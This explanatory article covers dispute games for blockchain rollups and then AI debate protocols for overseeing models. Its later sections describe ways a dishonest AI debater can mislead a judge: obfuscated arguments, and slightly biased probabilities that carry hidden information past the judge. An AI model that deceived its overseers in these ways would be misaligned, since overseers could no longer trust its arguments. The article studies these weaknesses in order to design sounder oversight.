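The idea is much older than blockchains. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces it to a 1988 paper that Uriel Feige wrote with two colleagues. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes the standard version, called a refereed game, in which one prover tries to convince the verifier to accept a claim and the other to reject it. Neither prover sees the other's messages. If the claim is true, the first prover must have a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the second does. If it is false, the second must have such a strategy against the first.

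Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that if competing provers can take a polynomial number of turns, the verifier can settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time. Most researchers believe a single prover could not convince the verifier of the answers to all these questions. If the competing provers get only one turn each, taken simultaneously, the limit is PSPACE, the same as for a single prover.

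*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol in which a client sends the same job to several cloud servers and is sure to find the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The only cryptographic assumption is that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The team built a prototype, Quin, that handled ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial clouds.

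An honest server in this scheme mostly runs the program and records its execution, so nobody has to translate the program into a circuit. In the same year, the best prover that Setty and colleagues could build for a single untrusted server did thousands of times as much work as running the computation directly. *Refereed Learning* reports that one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is now in commercial use.

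### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a program starts with the number 3 and doubles it eight times, taking the remainder after division by 101 each time. The correct sequence is 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 91, 81, 61. Carol reports a final result of 61, and Dan reports 60.

1. The referee asks both for the number after four steps. Both say 48, so the disagreement must begin in the second half.
2. It asks for the number after six steps. Carol says 91 and Dan says 90, so the disagreement begins at step five or six.
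3. It asks for the number after five steps. Both say 96.
4. The referee doubles 96 and subtracts 101. The answer is 91, so it rejects Dan's result.

Dan could have lied about the fourth number too, but this would only have moved the search to the first half. The two agree on the start and disagree on the end, so at some step they must go from agreeing to disagreeing. Unlike a sum-check, the game needs no random challenges.

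A real rollup's state includes every account's balance, which is far too much to post, so the players post hashes of the state. Whoever submits the last step includes enough evidence for the contract to check it.

Three halvings are enough for eight steps, and 26 are enough for 67 million. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, uses the second figure to estimate what one challenge would cost on Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup. The estimate is for a simplified version of Arbitrum's game, where the players narrow the dispute down to one block and a zero-knowledge proof settles it. Each halving takes about 500,000 gas and checking the proof takes 300,000:

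26 × 500,000 + 300,000 = 13,300,000 gas

At Shoup's assumed price of one ten-millionth of an ether per unit of gas, this costs about 1.3 ether, or roughly $2,700 at $2,000 per ether. The gas would fill less than a quarter of one Ethereum block at the mid-2026 limit. Nearly all of the cost comes from the halvings, because each one writes new data to Ethereum's permanent storage. Playing each pair of opponents as a separate match would avoid most of these writes and cut the cost to about 0.08 ether.

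A dispute game costs almost nothing to run when nobody disputes a result. In the cheapest game Shoup considers, the main running cost is the interest lost on a deposit, about $16 a year. Shoup estimates that proving every Arbitrum result in advance could cost as much as $14 million a year, though this estimate is deliberately high.

### Checking when nobody cheats

Somebody has to rerun the rollup's transactions to notice a false result. If false results are rare, this work almost never earns a reward, but if everyone stops doing it, cheating becomes profitable. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

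*opML* (2024), a proposal to use dispute games for machine-learning computations, analyzes a simple model with one submitter and one checker. The model has no stable outcome where the submitter never cheats and the checker always checks. In equilibrium, both act at random, and the submitter cheats with a probability equal to the cost of checking divided by the checker's gain from catching a false result, including any loss avoided. Larger rewards for the checker therefore make cheating rarer but can't eliminate it. For example, if checking costs $1 and catching a false result is worth $1,000, the submitter cheats one time in a thousand.

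Models designed for rollups have similar results. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) find no equilibrium without randomness if validators earn money only by finding false claims. In *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), validators can also challenge a claim without checking it, and the intended behaviour isn't an equilibrium there either.

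Truebit, an early system for moving computations off Ethereum, tried to solve the problem by planting errors. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the protocol forces the party doing the work to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and it pays a jackpot to checkers who report it. Checkers can't predict which tasks will have planted errors, so they have a reason to check them all.

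The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. A task that costs $1 to check needs a jackpot of at least $1,000, so the largest jackpot Truebit can afford limits the size of the tasks it can handle securely. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed dropping the planted errors and requiring several chosen parties to each submit an answer, so that none of them could stay idle.

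Arbitrum's protocol doesn't pay anyone to check posted results. Its documentation acknowledges the dilemma but points out that everyone with money on the rollup could lose it if a false result is accepted. Every node also checks results by default, so a company that already runs one for its own business pays little or nothing extra. This reasonably explains who will notice a false result, but not who will put up the money to fight it, since each user can still hope that somebody richer will.

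Arbitrum says later versions could include "attention challenges" that reward validators for doing their job. Mamageishvili and Felten found that if such tests are likely enough, checking every result is a validator's best strategy. *Looking for Attention* (2025) also proposes random tests, arguing that research on faster disputes assumes an honest validator is watching and ready to start one.

### Attackers with time and money

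A challenger who spots a false result has to get every move onto Ethereum before a deadline. An attacker who controlled enough of Ethereum's validators could keep those moves out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives this as the reason the major optimistic rollups chose challenge periods of about seven days. According to Arbitrum, the figure comes from a proposal by Vitalik Buterin and is the longest an attacker could hold up Ethereum before people stepped in. The deadline therefore depends on human intervention outside the game.

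Arbitrum limits the length of a dispute with a chess clock. Each player gets about a week for the whole game, plus a few hours for making the moves, and a player's clock runs only on their turn. One game can then take at most about two weeks, while allowing a week for every move would make it last for months.

However, one attacker can pose as many players, which is called a Sybil attack. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could have stalled the dispute system that Arbitrum deployed in 2020, where each player fought one opponent at a time. The attacker would have one player post a false result and several accomplices back the true one. The accomplices would then deliberately lose to the liar, one after another, as slowly as their clocks allowed. With ten players in all, the attacker could delay the outcome by about 20 weeks.

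An honest player would still have won eventually, but until then nobody could have withdrawn money from the rollup to Ethereum. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of just over ten well-known parties take part. Its security depended on at least one of them being honest, and an outsider who noticed a false result could not challenge it.

Letting all the games run at once would remove the delay, but it would let a rich attacker exhaust the honest side's funds. Every false claim costs the attacker a deposit, and to fight it the defender must spend fees and computing time and sometimes post a deposit too. The winner gets its money back when the game ends, but a defender who runs out of money before then loses. Donno (2024) says in *Fraud proofs war* that designers originally expected a single honest challenger to be enough to protect a rollup, and that exhaustion attacks make the matter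 much more complex.

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) redefines "one honest player" as a certain amount of resources spent on defending the truth. Under this definition, a design is secure if that amount stays small however much the attacker spends.

### BoLD and Dave

Arbitrum's current protocol, BoLD, and its competitor, Dave, both stop accomplices from losing on purpose. At the start, players commit to the whole history of the computation, not just its result. In the example above, Carol would post a single hash covering all eight numbers, and each of her later answers would have to match it. An accomplice who had committed to the true history could not later misreport the fourth number.

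Since nobody can misrepresent a history after committing to it, any number of strangers can take turns making moves for the true history without trusting or even contacting each other.

BoLD has been live on Arbitrum's main rollup since 12 February 2025, according to Arbitrum. Anyone can take part, and all challenges run at once. If the honest side can pay for its moves, it wins within seven days of the start of the dispute. An attacker can start a dispute at the end of the first seven-day window, so the wait can last up to 14 days.

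Arbitrum requires a player to deposit 3,600 ether to post a result, an amount based on the harm a false claim could do by delaying everyone's withdrawals. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion, and a week's interest on that at 5% a year was about $3.27 million. A dispute can cover as many as 2<sup>69</sup> steps, so the players narrow it down in three stages. The second and third stages require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Honest users can pool their money for any of these deposits.

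The later stages create a weakness because an attacker who posts false claims at one stage can force the honest side to make deposits at the next without making any there. Arbitrum compensates by making the earlier deposits larger. Under its pessimistic assumptions about fees, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every $1 that the defence spends. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required a deposit of a million ether to open a challenge.

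Dave limits how many opponents the honest side faces at once. It sorts the competing claims into groups of four and matches each claim against the other three in its group. A claim that fails to win all its matches gets a mark, and 21 marks eliminate it. The remaining claims form new groups for the next round. Dave allows repeated losses because censorship may have made an honest defender miss a deadline. Making the defender lose a round this way takes at least eight hours of censorship, and Nehab and colleagues assume that the attacker can censor for at most a week in total, or 21 times eight hours.

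The number of rounds grows slowly as the attacker adds players. With 16 claims, a dispute takes at most about 22 days without censorship. With a million claims, it takes about 35 days, or 50 if the attacker also uses its whole week of censorship.

Nehab and colleagues compared the designs under an attack in which the adversary spends 3 million ether. Their table includes a single-stage version of BoLD. It also includes PRT, an earlier design from the same group that works like a knockout tournament.

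| Design | Deposit (ether) | Other expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Arbitrum chose the three-stage version. To survive this attack, its defenders would need to raise about 465,000 ether, or $930 million at Shoup's exchange rate, within days, though they would get it back afterwards. An honest challenger with ordinary funds would notice the false result but still lose the dispute.

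Shoup explains why a one-stage game would be so much cheaper. Suppose the attacker has a budget T, each claim needs a deposit B, and defeating a claim costs P. The attacker can post T/B false claims, so the defence costs up to (T/B) × P + B. A smaller deposit allows more false claims, but a larger one is harder for the defender to afford. The total is lowest when B = √(TP), where it equals 2√(TP). With T at 3 million ether and P at 1.3, that is about 4,000 ether, as in the table. In Dave, the cost of defence grows only with the logarithm of T.

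But in Dave an attacker can cause delays cheaply. Shoup calculates that a single false claim, with a deposit of 3 ether, adds 1.75 days to the normal week, even without censorship. If everyone on Arbitrum wanted to withdraw at once, the lost interest would be more than 200 ether. In a later reply, Shoup estimated that with an ordinary rate of withdrawals the loss would be only about 1.4 ether, which the deposit would more than cover.

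Both sides of this comparison have a stake in it, since Shoup helped write the BoLD paper and Nehab and colleagues designed Dave. Their figures are also calculations about hypothetical attacks. But they agree on the main trade-off, which is that BoLD settles disputes faster and Dave requires much less money from the defender.

Shoup found a third option that beats both on most measures. The defender plays the game against a few false claims, but once there are about ten, it posts a single zero-knowledge proof of the whole result instead, which by then is cheaper than continuing to play. The defence costs at most about 1.8 ether, including a deposit of 0.16 ether, however many false claims the attacker makes. In a simpler variant, the defender posts the proof at the first challenge, without any halving, but the deposit rises to 0.8 ether. Both versions are practical only because zero-knowledge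 proofs have become much cheaper.

### Optimism closes its game to the public

Optimism, another large rollup, opened its dispute game to everyone on 10 June 2024. In August, the Optimism Foundation closed it again because outside audits had found serious flaws, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). For the time being, only a trusted party run by OP Labs, Optimism's main developer, could post results.

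Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* lists 12 findings from three audits, two of which counted as high severity. In one, an attacker could have defeated a true result by submitting a computation that ran one block too long. In the other, the contract's model of a processor, which the referee uses to execute the disputed step, failed to check some memory addresses, so a program might have been able to overwrite its own code. OP Labs thought nobody could exploit this in practice, although a reply to the proposal points out that the auditors had rated the flaw "critical".

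With a less severe flaw, an honest challenger could have lost its deposit even though the game would still have reached the right result. People would contribute to a defence only because honest players are promised that they will always get their money back, and the flaw weakens that promise.

Mofi says nobody exploited any of the flaws and that users' money was never at risk. Optimism's rules hadn't required an audit of the game before its launch, because the Foundation could always fall back on trusted parties, and auditors had checked that fallback. The fallback worked as intended, but it invalidated users' pending withdrawals, and some users faced a wait of up to 13 days. Mofi proposed reopening the game on 11 September with the flaws fixed. According to another reply to *Upgrade Proposal #10*, the upgrade also fixed three problems that the audits had missed.

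In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, krst and Sinkas voted for the repair on behalf of L2BEAT, a group that tracks the security of rollups. But they worried that repeated use of the fallback would damage confidence in the game, and quoted their colleague Donno on what might follow. A rich attacker could post false results and then claim to have found a bug that would make defenders lose their deposits. Nobody could quickly tell whether the claim was true, so people might refuse to put money into the defence, and the attacker could win even if the game had no bugs.

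The fallback also changes whom users have to trust. Optimism's security council is a group of people with emergency powers over the rollup. While the game works, a small honest minority on the council can keep the rollup safe. Another participant in the discussion argued that if the rollup often runs on its fallback, its users depend on more than 75% of the council being honest, which defeats the purpose of the game.

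Shoup, too, suggests a security council as a backstop for anyone who doesn't fully trust zero-knowledge proofs. A council works well with a dispute game because people have a week to act before a false result becomes final. A rollup that accepted proofs immediately would leave its council no time to stop a false one, and adding a delay for the council would bring back the week's wait.

Repeatedly halving a disagreement reveals who is lying only if the referee correctly executes the single step that remains and enforces the rules of the game. The theory assumes the referee does both, and this assumption failed in Optimism's case.

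### Base replaces the game

Base, a rollup developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, opened a dispute game to the public in October 2024. It replaced the game in May 2026 with an upgrade called Azul, as The Block's *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade* (2026) reports.

Base complained that a single dispute under the old system could take dozens of transactions, and the rules had to leave honest players time to respond to each. It also found the contract hard to build and later to maintain, because it had to imitate a whole processor. A dispute played out in full required hundreds of ether in deposits. The most serious problem, described in Base's technical documentation, was that an incorrect result could become final if challengers couldn't afford to fight every false claim. Base says centralised safeguards reduced that risk, but it didn't want to depend on them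 permanently.

Under the new system, every result needs a proof from the start. It can come from either of two sources:

- **Trusted hardware.** A sealed-off part of an Amazon server reruns the transactions and signs the result with a key that never leaves it. These proofs are cheap, but users have to trust Amazon, and only approved machines can produce them.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** Anyone can submit one, made with Succinct's SP1. It overrules the hardware if the two disagree.

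If two proofs of the same kind contradict each other, the contract automatically disables the prover responsible. Such a pair would therefore expose a flaw like the one in Zcash's Orchard pool. But somebody still has to produce the second proof, and two provers with the same flaw might produce the same false result.

A result with both kinds of proof becomes final after one day. A result with only one kind originally took seven days, but an upgrade called Beryl reduced this to five. The remaining delay gives people time to notice and disable a faulty prover.

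Most withdrawals still take the slower route. Base (2026) says the one-day route is "rarely used" because of the cost of generating the zero-knowledge proof. Proving an Ethereum block now costs less than a cent, but Base processes much more computation than Ethereum and plans to keep expanding. Base aims to rely entirely on zero-knowledge proofs, with almost instant withdrawals (Base, 2026).

For now, Base usually relies on a signature from an Amazon server and allows several days for objections. Anyone can challenge a result, and a successful challenger wins the deposit behind the false result. Base also runs its own challenger as a backstop. It still needs an honest party watching, but that party now pays for one proof instead of a long series of moves and deposits.

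The theory of dispute games guarantees the right result only if an honest challenger can play every game to the end. Base abandoned its game partly because it could not be sure that honest challengers would always have enough money to do that.

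## Debate protocols on paper: what an honest debater must be able to compute

An honest challenger in a dispute game only has to rerun a program that both sides already have. An honest debater may have to do far more, because the questions AI debate is meant to answer rarely come with an agreed program, and the opponent chooses the argument. Since 2018, theorists have proposed protocols, or rules for running a debate, that reduce what the honest debater has to compute. Each works only for certain kinds of question or argument.

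### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In 2018 Irving and colleagues studied an idealised debate in which the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time and the debaters, Alice and Bob, can compute anything. Without debaters, the judge can settle only questions solvable in polynomial time. If Alice can make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have short proofs it can check. If Bob can then reply, the question becomes whether Alice can make a statement that no reply from Bob would defeat.

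More turns add more layers of this kind. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play decides every question in PSPACE. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every question in PSPACE has this form. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the outcome of a simulation with exponentially many steps, as long as the description of the simulated system at any one moment stays small.

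*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of such a debate. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and its two inputs. For a computation of a billion elementary steps, the judge reads about 33 bits, 30 to learn which step Bob named and 3 to check it. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for anything debate can efficiently decide. No judge can manage with many fewer if the answer depends on every part of the question.

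A debate can require more computation than the honest debater can do. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs the correct total, and the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps for numbers of up to n bits. For 200-bit numbers, that is about 2<sup>100</sup> steps, an amount of work that designers of proof systems hope no forger can ever do.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical AI systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their theorem's main assumption is that debaters have unlimited computing power. No real model does, so nobody can test the assumption on one.

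### Obfuscated arguments

Two years later, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described trials of the game in which people debated physics questions before human judges. At first, the dishonest debaters got away with being evasive, or with using an ambiguous word and deciding later what they had meant by it. Rule changes dealt with these tricks.

Cross-examination was one of the changes. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen what was said after that statement. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of claims that debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class that two provers can prove when they cannot communicate with each other.

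Under the new rules, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument out of plausible steps, at least one of them false, without knowing which steps were false. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he solved the problem another way, but he can't locate the error. If the rules let him choose one step for the judge to check, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step and sides with Alice. Bob would need about 300 such debates for a 95% chance of exposing her, so checking all 100 steps would be less work for the judge.

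If the judge sides with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, true argument, and the protocol loses completeness. Siding with Alice instead gives up soundness. The judge can't tell whether Bob is honest, because in both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, another who doubts it, and a step that turns out to be fine.

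Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these statements is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

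Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Judges had no similar clue with the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they describe how. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then supports the subclaim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has been allowed to assume enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

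Honest arguments looked similar. One had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the leaf questions, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Researchers have concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only claims that those debaters could have proved in full. These claims correspond to the complexity class MA, named after Babai's Merlin and Arthur, which contains claims with a reasonably short written proof that a verifier with a source of randomness can check. This matters because experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

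The experiments show that the difficulty also arises outside number theory. The debaters were people, so the experiments don't show how often AI models would build such arguments or see through them.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by requiring the debater to write everything out. Their protocol, doubly-efficient debate, starts with a set of instructions that includes some calls for human judgment. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one instruction is to leave out any study with a clear flaw. A debate about the result goes like this:

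1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where they call for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, with at most one question to a human.

An honest Bob carries out the same instructions and looks for a difference. If the instructions take T steps, the honest debater's work is at most proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments is constant. The dishonest debater can use unlimited computing power, but this doesn't help because no amount of computing makes a wrong step right. In this setting, one can therefore prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

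People judge differently, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Alice might predict that 75% of raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with her prediction. The theorem for this version assumes that small errors in the predicted probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the result. Specifically, the chance of a given final answer may shift by at most K times the largest error in any single prediction. The number of human judgments needed grows as K<sup>2</sup>.

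That number doesn't depend on T, but with K = 1 the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the number grows and didn't try to minimise it. They also checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

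The judge has to allow some margin of error in Alice's probabilities, and Alice can misuse it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can bias its probabilities slightly, win as often as before, and use the bias to convey information about a question the judge never asked.

A more basic limitation is that the AI must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a plain-language account of the work, explains why this requirement may be too demanding. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to check the argument. If the model takes 1,000 steps, and each replaces 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full transcript has a million steps.

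Obfuscated arguments become possible again if Alice writes out only the 1,000 shortcuts and then expands just the one Bob chooses. This takes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but Bob now has to know which shortcut gave a false answer, and Alice can use shortcuts whose answers neither of them can check.

One proposed remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice could know what she claims by giving her a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows. For example, if her argument depended on knowing the factors of a large number, he could multiply two primes and ask her to factor the result. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* presents this as unfinished work that succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

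Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the protocol on models. Their theorem assumes that the transcript is complete and checkable and that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. They concede that the second assumption may overestimate what real systems can do.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 a new protocol went back to following only one branch of an argument, but Bob no longer had to find the flaw. In the current version, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

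1. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and also how likely each combination of them is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last one directly.

Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was and whether she correctly called it too high or too low. In the last round, the protocol compares his probability with the human judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares his estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for the claim's parts. If he gave a claim 90% and his estimates for the parts imply only 60%, Alice gains in proportion to the 30-point difference if she said "too high" and loses as much if she said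 "too low". Later rounds count for more, so Bob still loses overall if he lies for several rounds and then corrects himself.

In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that he has no idea which. By his estimate, each step then has a 99% chance of being true, and the conclusion is certainly false. To gain anything, Alice has to find a step where his estimate is wrong. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. A flaw that neither debater can find now counts against the debater who made the argument.

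Bob may not be as lucky with every argument, so the general proof has to show that he can always find good enough estimates. The estimates start as equal probabilities for all combinations and are corrected whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, she no longer can. With this method, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the gap doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are.

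Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could run this procedure. It proves that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says this reliance on an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable.

The other problem is the size of the gap. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 2<sup>300</sup> for 100, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits her argument into a few subclaims per round.

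### Stability

The probability estimates that defeat a false argument of 100 steps also defeat a true one. If every step is true, a dishonest Bob can still claim that exactly one is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any step, so Alice can gain very little by pointing to one.

For this reason, the protocol guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on a few subclaims.

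An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Suppose instead that Alice argues a drug works because most studies support it, and 40 out of 60 do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If an opponent spreads the errors evenly, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4. The value would be the same for 400 out of 600.

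When stability fails, debate loses completeness but keeps soundness. An honest estimator can still beat a false argument on average, but a true claim may lose if every argument Alice can find for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety. They point out that Alice needs only one stable argument for each claim, so training would reward her for finding it. But she must be able to answer all of that argument's subclaims correctly.

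It isn't clear how many important claims have such an argument. Mathematical proofs usually don't qualify, since one false lemma can ruin a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program such as Lean check the mathematical parts. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there would make all the evidence irrelevant. UK AISI's list is about the original version of the protocol, whose theorems assumed that everyone, including the estimator, already knew the unstable parts. UK AISI calls that assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

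The original version also contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are co-authors of the corrected version from July 2026.

That version still has no experiments. It recommends that anyone who tries the protocol on language models give the two debaters different jobs, ask for explicit probabilities, and update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The last recommendation follows from the theorem, which assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob finds a good response to it. It is still unknown how often real debates would meet the stability condition.

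### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule everyone accepted beforehand, such as "go with the majority of studies". Bob can then either show that the argument is too unstable, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

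Suppose again that Alice says 40 of 60 studies support the drug, but there is actually no majority. Then at least 10 of her 40 subclaims must be false, so if Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about the studies. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single false subclaim could have overturned the majority, and Bob's chance might have been only 1 in 50. With a limit of ρ = 4, she would have lost immediately.

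For other rules, Bob has to work out how often to pick each subclaim. He gives every subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. In the drug example, a weight of 1/10 for each of the 40 studies is enough, and the weights add up to 4. In general, the smallest possible total is the ρ of the stability condition. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so if Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he picks a wrong one with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

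His chance of picking a false subclaim in every one of d rounds is therefore at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is 1 in 1,024 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. A single debate is a weak test, but an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so repeating the debate only takes her time. About 4,700 debates would expose a false claim with 99% probability. By comparison, an argument with 60 subclaims at each of five levels would have about 778 million leaf questions if written out in full.

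Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the same argument, but the debaters would have to go through all 778 million questions. The new protocol needs thousands of human judgments, one for each debate, but gives the debaters far less work. Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim she puts forward, while Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

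The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, where an honest Bob had to adapt to Alice's strategy and the theorem covered his results only on average over many questions. Here the same simple strategy works against any Alice and on every question. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, and Li and colleagues expect training to find it more easily and reliably than the earlier kind of equilibrium.

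They have not tried this, and their paper is entirely theoretical. Researchers have tested debate on language models, but with a different aim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, compares full debates with debates that stop after the opening statements. This comparison can show whether the later exchanges help a judge, but it doesn't measure how often an honest model can find a stable argument for a true claim. Both of the newer protocols depend on the honest model being able to do this.

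### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if human judgment is a black box that the debaters can query but whose workings they can't use. In the example with ρ = 4 and five rounds, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 1,000 queries, and their protocol needs a few times that many.

The proof compares a case where the argument is sound with one where a few leaf questions have different answers, chosen so that the conclusion is false. Whatever questions a checker tends to ask, the changed answers can be assigned to questions it rarely asks. If it misses all of them, it cannot tell the two cases apart. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge, and can see the whole argument from the start.

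Queries here include Bob's predictions of human judgments as well as the judgments themselves, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, which uses a single human judgment and has the debaters predict the rest. The proof also requires the leaf questions to be different, because if all 100 steps of an argument depended on the same question, one query would be enough.

A protocol could get past this limit only by using something the proof leaves out. Bob can presumably solve the same problems as Alice, and a protocol might be able to exploit the fact that her computing power is also limited. It could also stop treating human judgment as a black box. Interactive proofs such as sum-check are powerful because they use the formula behind a computation, but Li and colleagues think doing the same with human judgment is implausible, since it would essentially mean reading its code.

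## Human judgment as an oracle: proofs about judges who err

In proving their limit, Li and colleagues treated human judgment as a black box, which complexity theorists call an oracle. A zkVM can prove that a program ran correctly, but if one step is to ask a reviewer whether a study is flawed, nobody can write circuit constraints that describe how the reviewer decides.

### Questions that nobody can ask

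The sum-check example concerned the values of g at four points, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), but the verifier finished by computing g(7,4). This last step causes trouble when g depends on human judgment. Suppose each of the four points stands for a study, and g is 1 if a reviewer calls the study flawed and 0 otherwise. The verifier still needs g(7,4), but there is no study (7,4) to show the reviewer.

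The simplest polynomial through the four judgments has a value at (7,4) that depends on all of them. If only study (1,1) is flawed, the polynomial is xy and the value is 28. If study (1,0) is also flawed, the polynomial is x and the value is 7. The verifier would have to collect every judgment to finish the check, and with a hundred variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> of them.

A result relativises if it stays true when all parties have access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because its proof turns the whole computation into polynomials. With a random oracle, PSPACE contains some questions whose answers no single prover can prove to a fast verifier. The theorem about two separated provers does not relativise either, for the same reason.

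Debate does relativise. Its proof uses only the fact that every question in PSPACE can be written as a game of alternating moves, and needs no algebra. The debaters make the moves and the judge checks the final position. If that check involves a human judgment, the judge asks for it, and the question is always one a person could be asked.

The alignment team at UK AISI argues that an interactive proof has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this position. The team offers it as a heuristic, accepts that someone may find a useful exception, and limits it to cases where something like a person does the checking. When a program can check the answer, the algebraic methods remain available.

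### One altered answer among a thousand

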